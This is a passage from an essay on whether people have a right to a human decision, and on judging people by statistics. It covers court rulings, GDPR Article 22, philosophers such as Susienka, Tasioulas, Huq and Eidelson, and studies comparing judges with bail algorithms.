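The 2023 decision on police data concerned laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that allowed the police to analyze linked databases automatically. The court found that the laws allowed this on grounds that were too weak. It reasoned that linking old records can produce new information, sometimes close to a full profile of a person. It also warned of discrimination, and of self-learning systems that depart so far from what people programmed that officials can no longer check them.

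Over the three rulings, the court's concern moved from what the state asks, to what it does with the answers, to what it can infer from them. None of the rulings required a human decision. Much the same objection would apply to a detective who assembled the same profile by hand, though she could do it to far fewer people.

Orwat uses this case law to identify where algorithmic sorting may violate dignity. It may do so through severe discrimination in access to things people need for a decent life, such as welfare, especially when they have no alternative. Feedback loops make this worse. If police send patrols to the places with the most recorded arrests, the patrols produce more arrests there, and residents cannot escape the classification by their own efforts. Some systems also infer emotions, character or political views from trivial data, and the resulting profiles can become so complete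 that they impose an identity on a person from outside. When an organization turns its rules into code, people may find nobody with the discretion to make an exception. Consent could make some of these practices acceptable, but it means little when people can't understand the terms or realistically refuse them. Orwat also objects to judging people by group statistics, which raises separate questions about individuality.

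The lawyers Mario Martini and David Nink, whom Orwat cites, take the narrower view that an automated administrative decision threatens someone's status as a subject only if it harms her without giving her an adequate way to defend herself. On their account, dignity mostly requires reasons and a hearing. A human has to be available because somebody must consider the objection. If software could do that properly, it is unclear what the claimant in the opening example could still complain about.

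### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives her one, at least if enough is at stake. The argument has five steps.

1. Some decisions cut to the core of a person's life, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. The decision-maker often has duties that come with a role, as a judge has toward a defendant and a doctor toward a patient.
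2. Whoever makes such a decision owes the person recognition respect. This means taking her seriously as a moral equal who is vulnerable to the decision.
3. Recognition respect requires someone to bear the decision's moral weight. That person must endorse it as her own judgement about this individual, aware of what it will do to the individual's life.
4. A machine cannot bear that weight. It can pursue goals and respond to its surroundings, but it has no self-consciousness or emotions, and it doesn't share the human vulnerability that makes compassion possible.
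5. A machine's decision therefore fails to respect the person, even if human experts would have decided the same way.

Susienka's objection applies even when the machine makes no mistake, whereas philosophers who worry about responsibility for AI usually ask whom to blame for its errors. A hospital might take full legal responsibility for its software and compensate patients generously for every error. But if the software correctly refused a patient treatment, nobody at the hospital would have faced what the refusal meant for her.

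Susienka adds that delegating grave decisions degrades the people who delegate them. Judges who have to impose a sentence themselves keep having to ask whether the law behind it is just. The philosopher John Dewey thought democracy depends on citizens' sense of "effective responsibility" for their society, and Susienka fears that they will lose it if machines make the hard decisions for them. This argument is partly a prediction, and it applies more to widespread delegation than to any single case.

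The fourth step depends on what machines are like, which could change. Susienka sees no sign that more autonomous AI systems will become capable of self-reflection, and adds that even a machine that could bear moral weight would not stand in the relationships that give judges and doctors their duties. This second argument is less secure than the original claim, because institutions create such roles and could presumably create new ones.

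The third step is more open to dispute. A judge who applies a mandatory sentence may think it far too harsh and not endorse it as her own judgement, but few people would say that every mandatory sentence violates dignity. Courts have said something close to this about the gravest penalties, though. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down automatic death sentences for murder, partly because they treated defendants as a faceless mass instead of as individual human beings. The case supports Susienka's claim that such decisions call for attention to the particular person. It also shows that a human judge's presence isn't enough, since human judges had pronounced those sentences.

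### Reciprocity between citizens

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, bases a similar conclusion on the relationship between citizens. He compares a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. A patient mostly wants the right diagnosis and may not care whether a doctor or a program makes it. But a defendant sentenced by a robot loses something, even if the sentence is less biased than a judge's would have been, because citizens under the rule of law answer to one another. A machine does not share in human solidarity, and nobody can hold it to account as they could a judge.

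Tasioulas's opponents judge a court by its output. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas 2023) discusses the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who would accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as those of human judges. Such a machine's decisions would conform to the law, but it might not use the law's rules to reach them, which Volokh thinks doesn't matter. Tasioulas opens the chapter with a passage from Plato about two kinds of doctor. The slaves' doctor prescribes without explaining or listening, while the free citizens' doctor talks with his patients and treats them only once they agree. Plato's speakers prefer the second doctor partly because his patients cooperate and learn, so the passage does not separate the value of the process from the value of its results as clearly as Tasioulas's argument requires.

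The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson have a more exact version of the reciprocity argument. According to a review in the online journal Jotwell, they think that people who judge others in a liberal democracy should themselves be vulnerable to judgement. Unlike a judge, a machine cannot be tried and sent to prison. In practice the vulnerability is uneven, since a wealthy judge is very unlikely to need the benefits she takes away. But she is still subject to the same law, and that may be all that reciprocity between citizens requires.

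Tasioulas also argues that some decisions involve several values that no common scale can measure, so more than one answer is reasonable. A bail decision, for example, involves the seriousness of the charge, the risk that the defendant will flee, and the effect of detention on her children. Two judges may weigh these differently without either being mistaken. Tasioulas thinks there can be good reason to leave such choices to people, who express and develop their characters in making them. This argument does not depend on what machines lack. It is attractive for choices about one's own life, such as a career, but a defendant might reasonably ask why her liberty should depend on the character her judge is developing. Tasioulas recognizes the tension between this kind of choice and consistency, and does not claim that either always outweighs the other. He also accepts that explainability, answerability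 and reciprocity do not by themselves settle the case against AI judges.

The philosopher Linda Eggert starts from a more general question than Tasioulas does. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, her project examines what people owe one another now that they can delegate decisions to AI, and whether they have a right against algorithmic decisions in some contexts. Tasioulas begins with an existing practice, the rule of law, and asks what a machine would remove from it, so his argument suits the courts but needs adapting for a hospital or a bank. Eggert draws on debates about rights, justice and democracy, so the grounds she considers could also apply outside the courts. Balliol College's *Ethics, AI, and the "right to a human decision"*, which announced a lecture by her, stresses that people need to understand why they hold their values, not just what those values are. The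 reason for the right determines its scope. For instance, a right based on reciprocity between citizens would not obviously protect a foreign visitor, but one based on what any person owes another would.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known legal form of this idea is Article 22 of Europe's GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It replaced a similar article in a 1995 directive. Ulrich Dammann and Spiros Simitis, who wrote a commentary on the directive, said the earlier article was meant to stop computers from reducing people to objects.

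The exceptions are wide. An organization may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the article regulates automated decisions more than it prohibits them, and doubts that it protects dignity well enough.

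The word "solely" seemed to let companies easily avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommended. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. A German woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit agency SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and said that its clients made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the woman could have been left without an explanation, because the lender that made the formal decision could not explain the score and the agency that could explain it would have had no duty to do so. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person objects.

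The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would list the conditions under which organizations may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also specify that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. The package's changes to the AI Act became law in July 2026, but the change to Article 22 is in a separate proposal, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Britain has already relaxed its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the general restriction covers only significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organizations may automate other significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them contest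 the result with a human.

Susienka's argument would require something different from all of these rules, which treat a lender's refusal and a much more serious decision alike. Where an exception applies, a human gets involved only after the machine has decided and the person affected has complained. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right has failed on every ground people give for it, including dignity, and that the law should find other ways to support human agency.

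### Whether dignity is too vague

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that appeals to dignity can decide anything until someone defines the word. He cites a 2011 survey that found five meanings in US Supreme Court opinions alone. Orwat and colleagues favor the concept, but they concede that nobody has yet worked out the features that would show when an automated decision violates dignity, and they call for lawmakers to define those features in advance.

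Le Moli (2022) argues in *AI vs Human Dignity* that dignity can legally require a human to do a task even where AI would do it better. Most of the paper's examples, however, are cases such as cameras in changing rooms, employers who demand sensitive information, and welfare systems that shut out people without digital skills. These plausibly violate dignity, but having a human decide would fix hardly any of them, since a guard watching a changing room, for example, is no better than a camera.

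Dignity, like justice, is vague but still useful. The German court readily applied the object formula to the passengers on a hijacked plane, but in less extreme cases the formula needs a more specific principle to settle the question. In the microcensus decision, for example, the court announced a ban on cataloguing people and then allowed the questionnaire. Susienka's principle is specific enough to test, because one can ask whether somebody endorsed a decision as a judgement about the particular person concerned. It is less clear which decisions are grave enough to require such an endorsement, and Susienka leaves that question to public debate.

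### Signing off a score

One compromise is to have an official approve the machine's recommendations. An official who approves 400 scores a day has about a minute for each and can hardly consider how it will affect someone's life. The legal scholar Karen Yeung warns that such officials become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control. Susienka doubts that officials would often overrule the machine, because disagreeing takes time and exposes them to criticism.

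An official doesn't have to overrule the machine to respect the person she is deciding about. A doctor who always accepts the laboratory's blood results still decides on the treatment herself. She knows what the test measures and when to distrust it, and she has to tell the patient what it means. An official who uses a risk score in the same way could take responsibility for her decision even if she never departed from the score. To do so, she needs the authority to reject the score, enough time to think about the person and some understanding of why the score is high. If the system is opaque, she can vouch for the score's reliability but can't endorse the reasons behind it, because she doesn't know them.

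The SCHUFA ruling only partly fits this analysis. It prevents a lender from escaping the law with a token signature, but it tests how strongly the lender relies on the score. A loan officer who carefully considered an applicant's situation and then followed the score might look the same from outside as one who never opened the file.

### Huq's case against the right

Susienka lists Huq among the advocates of a right to a human decision, but Huq argues against it. He points out that people choose a machine's data and goals and test its results, so no decision today is free of human involvement. The right must therefore mean a right to have a human step in after the machine has classified someone. Huq considers justifications based on accuracy, the interests of the person classified, how the state ought to act and wider effects on society, and finds that none supports a general right.

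On dignity, he objects that being judged by a human may be more degrading than being judged by a machine. A claimant might have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her. Many people would prefer an impersonal machine. This is true, but it is a stronger objection to forcing human decisions on people than to letting them ask for one. Susienka accepts that someone who has suffered biased treatment might reasonably choose the machine.

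Huq's argument about appeals is harder to answer. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had confused her with someone else, until one conscientious official looked into it. Huq argues that human review is less clearly worthwhile than her case suggests, because people with bad claims will appeal too, richer and better-informed people are more likely to appeal, and reviewers cannot reliably tell honest appellants from dishonest ones.

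The benefit office's first tool shows how the gains could disappear. It flags 140 innocent people and 560 overclaimers across the two groups, and misses another 140 overclaimers. Suppose half of the innocent people it flags appeal and a reviewer clears 80% of them, while 30% of the flagged overclaimers appeal and the reviewer wrongly clears a third of them. The reviewer would then correct 56 errors and make 56 new ones.

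| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people penalized | 140 | 84 |
| Overclaimers who escape | 140 | 196 |
| Total mistakes | 280 | 280 |

The reviewer clears 56 innocent people and lets 56 overclaimers go, so the total number of mistakes does not change. Huq infers from evidence on human overrides that the total often rises. But whether review is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake is. If penalizing an innocent family is worse than missing an overpayment, the office in this example should keep its reviewer. Huq is right that reversing a correct decision does harm, which in a bail case may be a violent crime. That supports recognizing a right to a human decision in some kinds of cases and not others, but it does not show that there is no such right.

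Huq would rather give people a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", backed by audits of the whole system. Audits, like the quality control that Citron proposed, can catch faults that affect many claimants at once, but they would do little for someone with an unusual problem that no database records. Huq answers that a better system would collect the missing information, and that many laws already limit officials to a fixed list of facts.

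He suggests that any remaining demand for a human may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", and that the next generation may find machine decisions ordinary. He may be right about the next generation, but conventions often determine what counts as disrespect. Leaving a funeral early to take a call is insulting only because of what people understand it to mean, but it is still insulting. If people now understand an automated life sentence as a sign that nobody thought the defendant worth an hour's attention, an institution that knows this has a reason not to impose one. That reason could disappear as customs change, unlike Susienka's, which rests on what the decision-maker owes the person, whether or not the person minds.

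Huq's argument therefore succeeds against a general right like Article 22, which covers credit checks as well as more serious matters, and against anyone who defends the right as a way to reduce mistakes. It does not refute Susienka's narrower claim, partly because Huq assumes that a right must improve either results or the person's experience. He concedes that he has no complete answer to the view that the state's legitimacy depends on people taking part in decisions about them.

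### If the system were accurate, unbiased and explainable

Many complaints about dignity would not apply to a system that made very few mistakes, had no bias against any group and could give its reasons in plain language. Such a system would not degrade people through false classifications or leave them guessing what they had done wrong. Martini and Nink's objection would not apply either, provided that the system could consider a reply.

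The objection to total profiles would get stronger. As Orwat points out, even an accurate profile can overpower a person's own account of who she is, and the more accurate it is, the less room she has to dispute it. But this is a reason to limit the information the system has, not to have a human use it.

Susienka's argument would still hold, since Susienka already assumes that the machine gets the right answer. So would the demand that judges be subject to the law they apply. Tasioulas's point about competing values would also hold, because where several answers are reasonable, there is no single correct one for a system to find, and someone has to choose between them.

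These arguments give a reason for human decisions, but other reasons can outweigh it, and Susienka allows that a machine may sometimes be the best option overall. Suppose judges wrongly jail 60 of every 1,000 defendants and a machine would wrongly jail 40. Insisting on judges shows recognition respect to all 1,000 but puts 20 more innocent people in prison, and those people could fairly question whether this respects them.

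That reason is weakest where the question is purely one of fact. Whether a claimant received €300 too much is like the cancer diagnosis, and software that gets it right hardly insults her. The decision to stop all her payments when she has two children and is behind on the rent is much more like a criminal sentence. If the office can use human judgement at only one point, it should use it for the decision to stop payments and let the software choose which files to open.

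## Whether judging by statistics fails to treat people as individuals

Suppose a human official stops a claimant's payments only because the tool flagged her and 80% of its flags are right. The claimant can object that the 80% comes from other people's files and that the official has found out nothing about her. Defenders of dignity tend to take this objection seriously, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Defenders of accurate scores tend to reply that nobody can learn much about a person without comparing her with others.

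### "Don't judge me by my group"

In *Differences That Make a Difference*, Hinsch (2022) imagines an ambitious young woman whose employer hesitates to promote her because women of her age more often give up careers for family reasons. She has never considered doing so, and she asks him not to judge her by her group. She objects that he is drawing a conclusion about her from a fact about other women, even if his statistics are right and he has nothing against women.

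The complaint that people aren't being treated as individuals is easy to confuse with other complaints. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly 2018) uses a 1965 protest to separate them. Staff at Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter, refused to serve anyone who looked gay because the management considered young gay customers rowdy. The protesters' leaflet asked staff to look at how each person behaved. That demand would have made sense even if gay customers had been rowdier on average, so the complaint is different from one about inaccuracy. It is also different from a complaint about treating people as numbers. The US government reduced Miné Okubo's family to "No. 13660" when it interned Japanese Americans in 1942, but a teacher who grades papers by number does so to be fair.

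The complaint, stated precisely, is that judging a person by her group membership wrongs her even when the generalization is sound. In this form, it is too broad. Beeghly gives the example of a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store and expects help from a stranger in a uniform. The child judges the stranger by his apparent group without wronging anyone.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued against this complaint in general terms in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He doubted that it was even plausible to think, as many people do, that relying on sound generalizations is wrong. All judgement relies on generalization, even when it looks individual. A reference from a former employer seems to be about one applicant alone, but it helps to predict her performance only because people who worked well in one job usually work well in the next. Hinsch concludes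 that "don't judge me by my group" leads to "don't judge me by my past", which nobody can reasonably demand in general. An official who followed both demands would have no basis for a decision.

Schauer also pointed out that fairness sometimes calls for less individual treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his example of airport screening, where everyone's bag is scanned even though some passengers are much less likely than others to carry a weapon. Most people consider this fair and would be suspicious of an airport that searched only passengers with a high risk score.

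Schauer's reply refutes the view that officials should never generalize, but it doesn't show that every sound generalization is an acceptable basis for every decision. The claimant can accept that the official has to generalize from something and still ask why she generalized from two changes of address when she could have looked at a bank statement.

### Using all the information

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed in 2011 that one treats a person as an individual if and only if one takes into account all the relevant information reasonably available about her. This information can be statistical. Hinsch describes a neighborhood where many borrowers default but self-employed women do so much less often. A bank that knows their occupation should use the lower default rate for self-employed women, which is still a statistic. If it judges them by the neighborhood's rate instead, it fails to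 treat them as individuals, as did the lender that gave every member of a group the same score of 70%.

Hinsch adds a requirement for exceptions that officials know about. He takes it from Aristotle's account of equity, the virtue of departing from a good rule in a case it doesn't fit. Acting on a sound profile can be fair when an official has no other information, but it becomes unfair if she knows, or could easily find out, that the profile is wrong about the person she is judging.

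However, more information does not always produce a better estimate. Suppose the benefit office has 10,000 past cases and compares each new claimant with past claimants who match her exactly. Five yes/no details divide the cases into 32 types with about 300 cases each, and ten details divide them into 1,024 types with about ten each. If eight of the ten past claimants who match her had overclaimed, the estimate would be 80%, but a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 94%. If 800 of 1,000 similar people had overclaimed, the interval would run from 77% to 82%. None of these figures is uniquely hers either, because she belongs to many groups with different rates, as Hu argued against calibration.

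The philosophical objection to Lippert-Rasmussen's definition is that it has little to do with people. Beeghly points out that, by this definition, someone who forms an opinion about a cup in her cupboard without using all the available information fails to treat the cup as an individual, but she does nothing wrong. Eidelson, quoted in Munch and Knudsen's *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, objects that the definition turns a complaint about a particular way of relating wrongly to someone into a general demand for "epistemic conscientiousness". Lippert-Rasmussen might not mind these objections because, according to Beeghly, he doubts that failing to treat people as individuals is wrong in itself, and explains wrongful discrimination by the harm it does.

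"Reasonably available" also needs careful interpretation when the decision-maker is an institution. If a benefit office designs forms that don't ask why a claimant moved house, the official who reads her file can't know the reason, but the office could have asked. To protect her, the definition has to cover what the office could have found out with effort or expense that is modest compared with what she stands to lose.

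### Attending to people's choices

Eidelson (2020) separates two meanings of "treating people as individuals" to explain why people deserve a kind of attention that cups do not. The thin sense means deciding case by case, as a town does when it tests every dog for aggression instead of banning certain breeds. The thick sense concerns respect. A patient who wished her doctor would treat her "as an individual and not as my weight" wanted more precise medicine, but she also thought the doctor related to her as if nothing else about her mattered.

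Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals means respecting their autonomy, which is their capacity to make their own choices and so shape their lives and characters. On his view, judgments about people must therefore meet two conditions.

- The character condition requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how she has used her autonomy to shape her life, if the evidence is relevant and reasonably available.
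- The agency condition forbids predicting her choices in a way that disparages her ability to make them. Expecting a woman at a party to pick up a baby because most women there have done so leaves her a choice. Expecting it because biology compels her does not.

Neither condition rules out judging people by statistics. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, had already described the requirement as a form of recognition respect, not a ban on generalizing. An employer who rejects a man for an old conviction despite clear evidence that he has rebuilt his life violates the character condition. Even an inference from race violates this condition only if it takes the place of evidence of the person's own choices. Eidelson thinks ignoring race can also fail to treat someone as an individual, for instance when a college takes at face value grades that biased teachers have lowered.

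For the benefit office, this means that an official who looks only at household size and changes of address fails a claimant whose file also contains two letters in which she reported a pay rise on her own initiative, because the letters reflect how she has chosen to deal with the office. But suppose her employer sent the office the wrong wage figures. That would be the most important fact in her case, yet it is not an exercise of her autonomy, so Lippert-Rasmussen's definition covers it more naturally than Eidelson's.

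Other objections are about the link between autonomy and individuality. Munch and Knudsen note that wrongly locking someone up disregards her autonomy without obviously disregarding her individuality. They propose that people should instead be attentive to others as agents, who act on their own beliefs, desires and intentions, and sometimes act together as a group. Beeghly objects that Eidelson's conditions miss some obvious wrongs. For example, a man on a bus passes a gay rights protest and thinks "degenerate pedophiles". He can't get off to learn about anyone's life, and he needn't deny that the protesters make their own choices, so he may meet both conditions. Beeghly concludes that the complaint about individuality covers only some wrongful stereotyping and always depends on a deeper value, such as respect. This conclusion is reasonable, and Eidelson can accept it because he never claimed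 that the complaint explains every wrong.

### The rodeo and the blue bus

On all the accounts so far, an official may rely on statistics if she has nothing better. A puzzle about courts suggests that even this may be too permissive when the decision imposes a serious burden.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organizers sue one spectator for the price of a ticket, with no evidence except these numbers. A civil court normally asks whether a claim is more likely true than false, and the probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, but few people think he should lose. By the same reasoning, the organizers could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, collecting 1,499 ticket prices for 1,000 seats.

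A higher probability doesn't remove the difficulty. In a 1971 article, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe discussed a pedestrian who is hit by a blue bus and whose only evidence against a bus company is that it runs four-fifths of the blue buses in town. The probability that the bus was the company's is 80%, the same as for a flag from the benefit office's tool. In a second town, two companies run equal numbers of buses, and a witness who identifies buses correctly 80% of the time says that the bus belonged to one of them. The probability is again 80%, but most people would be much more willing to hold that company liable.

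Philosophers have looked for the difference in how the evidence is connected to the fact. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a court needs evidence with a suitable causal link to what happened. The accident caused the witness's testimony but has no such link to the company's share of the buses. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that good evidence is sensitive, meaning that it would probably have been different had the fact been different. If a rival's bus had hit the pedestrian, the witness would probably have named the rival, but the company's market share would still have been 80%. They defend sensitivity partly by appeal to incentives, since a spectator who expects to lose in court whether or not he pays has no legal reason to buy a ticket.

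Using statistics doesn't by itself create the puzzle, since courts convict people on DNA matches, whose weight depends on how rare a profile is. But DNA evidence is sensitive to who left the blood, because if someone else had left it, the suspect's profile would almost certainly not have matched.

A defender of accurate scores can reasonably reply that refusing market-share evidence also harms people. In 100 accidents like Tribe's, always ruling for the company would be wrong 80 times and leave 80 injured people without compensation, while always ruling against it would be wrong only 20 times. However, the second policy would also make the company pay for the 20 accidents its rivals caused, and the rivals would never pay for their bad driving.

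Much of a claimant's file is like the market share, because her household size and changes of address would be the same even if she had reported all her income. A payslip for wages she didn't declare is more like the witness, because it wouldn't exist if she hadn't earned them. If the office stopped payments based on its flags alone, it would be right in 560 cases and wrong in 140, and many of those 140 people could have done nothing to avoid losing their payments.

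Probability alone can still justify some burdens. A health authority may ask someone to stay at home for a week because there is a 10% chance that she has caught a dangerous disease. The request doesn't accuse her of anything, and she could infect others before better evidence is available. The benefit office can defend opening a file on similar grounds, since an inspector opens it to get evidence about the claimant herself. Penalizing her is different, because a penalty implies that she did something wrong, and the office has time to check whether she did.

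### The right to be an exception

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) propose a legal right that addresses this worry. Every rule learned from data fits some people badly, and nobody can list them in advance, because anyone who could would correct the rule. They may belong to a type that is rare in the data, or differ from others in a detail nobody recorded. Cen and Raghavan therefore argue that a decision-maker must not presume that a rule fits the person she is judging. She must take care, in proportion to the possible harm, to rule out that the person is an exception. If that harm is serious, she should presume that the person is an exception until she has enough reason to think otherwise.

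The right has three components:

- Harm determines how demanding the other two are. If little is at stake, a cursory look is enough.
- Individualization is how far the rule takes account of relevant information about this person.
- Uncertainty is what remains unknown. Some of it is epistemic, which means that more information could reduce it. The rest is aleatoric, which means that nothing anyone could know at the time would remove it.

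Uncertainty is a separate component because even a perfectly individualized rule may not be certain enough. Cen and Raghavan imagine an official who must decide whether to confine a newborn for life because the child might commit murder. Even if she used every fact available at birth, whether the child became a murderer would depend far too much on what happened later. Similarly, they argue that college applicants could do better or worse than any past student they resemble. Treating a prediction about applicants as certain would hold them responsible for other students' performance.

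Cen and Raghavan base the right on "dignity as recognition", which requires respect for what is particular about each person. This is narrower than Darwall's recognition respect, which people deserve simply as persons. Their legal model is individualized sentencing, which the US Supreme Court required for defendants facing the death penalty in *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978). In 2012 the Court extended the idea to juveniles facing life without parole. Cen and Raghavan consider dignity too malleable to apply directly to data-driven decisions, so they break the right into components that both lawyers and programmers can use.

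A mistake is neither necessary nor sufficient for violating the right to be treated as an individual. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate it even when the coin happened to give the correct sentence, while an official who took proper care would respect it even if she turned out to be wrong.

A claimant whose flag is 80% likely to be right has a one-in-five chance of being an exception. If the flag leads only to a polite letter, the office needs to do very little. Before it stops her payments, it would have to assess what losing them would do to her, check whether the tool uses enough relevant information about people in her situation, and make sure that the official sees the one-in-five chance of error and not just the words "high risk". Almost all the uncertainty in her case is epistemic, because she either has overclaimed or has not, and her bank statements may show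 which, so the right would usually require the office to check them. A judge predicting whether a defendant will reoffend can't look up the answer, so the right may require the judge not to inflict the harm.

If the office stopped the payments anyway, the claimant could contest the decision under a three-stage procedure that Cen and Raghavan adapt from US employment law. She would first show that the office had neglected harm, individualization or uncertainty. The office could reply that doing better would have taken significant resources or harmed others disproportionately. She could then propose a workable alternative, such as a phone call and a request for documents. Suppose this costs $100 for each of the 700 flagged claimants and always reveals the truth. The office would spend $70,000 to protect 140 innocent people. That is $500 per person, which is hard to call excessive if each of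 them would otherwise lose two months' income.

Some of this follows from the ordinary rule for setting a threshold. If wrongly stopping someone's payments is nine times as bad as missing an overclaim, the threshold is 90%, and a flag that is 80% reliable falls short. The right adds a duty to look for more evidence and to justify the use of the rule in advance. It also shifts the burden of proof. Like the presumption of innocence, the presumption that someone is an exception is not an estimate of probability, so it can be rational even when she probably isn't one. The weak point is the phrase "sufficiently confident". Cen and Raghavan leave the measurement of harm to others, so a court would still have to decide how much confidence a given harm requires.

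### One refusal and every refusal

Even an accurate rule can be wrong about someone, and a rule can also be arbitrary. Suppose a lender's model has picked up a meaningless pattern and turns down applicants whose phone numbers end in 7. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrariness is a moral concern only in special circumstances. They write in the conference abstract that an isolated arbitrary decision need not wrong the person it misclassifies. This is plausible for an applicant rejected over her phone number, since the lender didn't owe her a loan, the rule demeans nobody, and she can apply elsewhere.

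Creel and Hellman object to systematic exclusion, which can cut people off from many opportunities for no good reason. It can arise when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data. Suppose 1,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to ten lenders, and every lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a given applicant is one in ten billion, so almost certainly everyone gets a loan. If the lenders use the same model, all ten refuse the same 100 people. An auditor who checked one lender at a time would find the same error rate in both cases.

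Cen and Raghavan describe how such exclusion can reinforce itself. If several welfare agencies use one fraud model and later train new models on the people they accepted, the new models may keep rejecting people whom the first one wrongly rejected. These people need not share a race or sex, so discrimination law may not help them.

Hinsch takes a similar view of discrimination. If only one employer in town refused to hire women, Hinsch would call this morally objectionable but not wrongful discrimination, because the rejected women could easily work elsewhere. This is harder to accept than Creel and Hellman's claim, since refusing to hire someone for being a woman can demean her even if she quickly finds a better job. By Creel and Hellman's reasoning, though, an arbitrary refusal by a benefit office is much harder to defend than one by a lender, because a claimant has no competing office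 to apply to and a single refusal shuts her out.

### What evidence could settle

Part of the disagreement about treating people as individuals is factual. The office could fully investigate everyone it flags, along with a random sample of the people it clears, and record what each further piece of information revealed and cost. If a cheap check caught most of the 140 errors, people who care only about accuracy and people who care about dignity would want it equally. If no information the office could obtain distinguished the 140 from the 560, Lippert-Rasmussen's definition would require nothing more of the office. Lenders' records could show how often every lender refuses the same applicants. Surveys could help assess another of Eidelson's points, that social conventions can make an otherwise harmless judgement disrespectful, much as they make it insulting to spit in someone's direction.

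But suppose two offices each penalize 700 people, 560 of them correctly. The first relied only on flags and never read the letters it had from claimants, while the second read everything. If the penalties and their effects are the same, someone who judges institutions only by results has to say that the innocent people at the first office have no extra complaint. On Eidelson's view they do, because the office ignored what they had made of their own lives. More data could not settle the disagreement, because both sides already agree on every fact about the case.

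## Whether people decide more justly than machines

Objections to automated decisions often assume that the alternative is a careful and fair-minded official. If the official who would actually decide is hurried or prejudiced, a claimant may be better off with the machine, and an office that knows this may have a duty to her to use it. Most of the evidence comparing people with machines comes from American criminal courts.

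### The case for automation

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges, much of it discouraging. Asylum judges differ enormously in how they decide, even where courts assign cases at random. Some judges also alternate between outcomes more often than chance would produce, as if a run of similar decisions meant that the opposite one was due. Judges say they weigh many factors when they set bail, but in one experiment a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of three-quarters of the participants.

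In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate how often Black and white defendants would misbehave if released. They attribute two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions, rather than to differences in risk.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that automation could make discrimination much easier to prove. A manager who favors men can lie about his reasons, and he may not know them himself. Reading an algorithm's code does not generally reveal what it will do either, but an investigator can run it as often as she likes. She can change one detail of an application and see whether the score changes, which she can't do with the manager.

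Suppose a company's hiring tool picks fewer women than men for sales jobs. The tool may directly count being a woman against applicants. The programmers may have told it to predict managers' ratings when they should have chosen sales, or they may have left out details that would have shown women's strengths. If an investigator rules out all of these, the gap probably reflects differences that existed before anyone applied, such as worse training. That wouldn't make the gap just, but changing the tool would not be the obvious remedy.

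Kleinberg and colleagues, like Hellman, think that data on race can make an algorithm more accurate. If teachers write weaker recommendations for Black students than they deserve, an algorithm with this data can detect the pattern and raise its predictions for those students.

All this depends on companies keeping their training data and letting investigators examine it. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules requiring this, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Loomis, who never learned the weights behind his COMPAS score, got none of the benefits they describe. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) argues that when the records are available, examining a model is almost certainly cheaper than examining human decision-makers through affidavits, testimony and tests for bias.

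An algorithm can discriminate without anyone intending it. In New York's bail data, even a sophisticated learning algorithm discriminates against Black defendants, although race is not one of its inputs. But discrimination is much easier to correct in an algorithm than in a judge. Programmers can measure it and remove it, and the corrected predictions are also more accurate.

### The New York bail study

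The best-known comparison of judges with a machine is a 2018 study of bail in New York by Jon Kleinberg and others. They trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated letting it decide whom to jail. They estimated that it could have reduced crime, which here mostly means failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The algorithm could do either while also reducing racial disparities. Because nine of every ten people in the city's jails were Black or Hispanic, most of the people it kept out of jail would be Black or Hispanic too.

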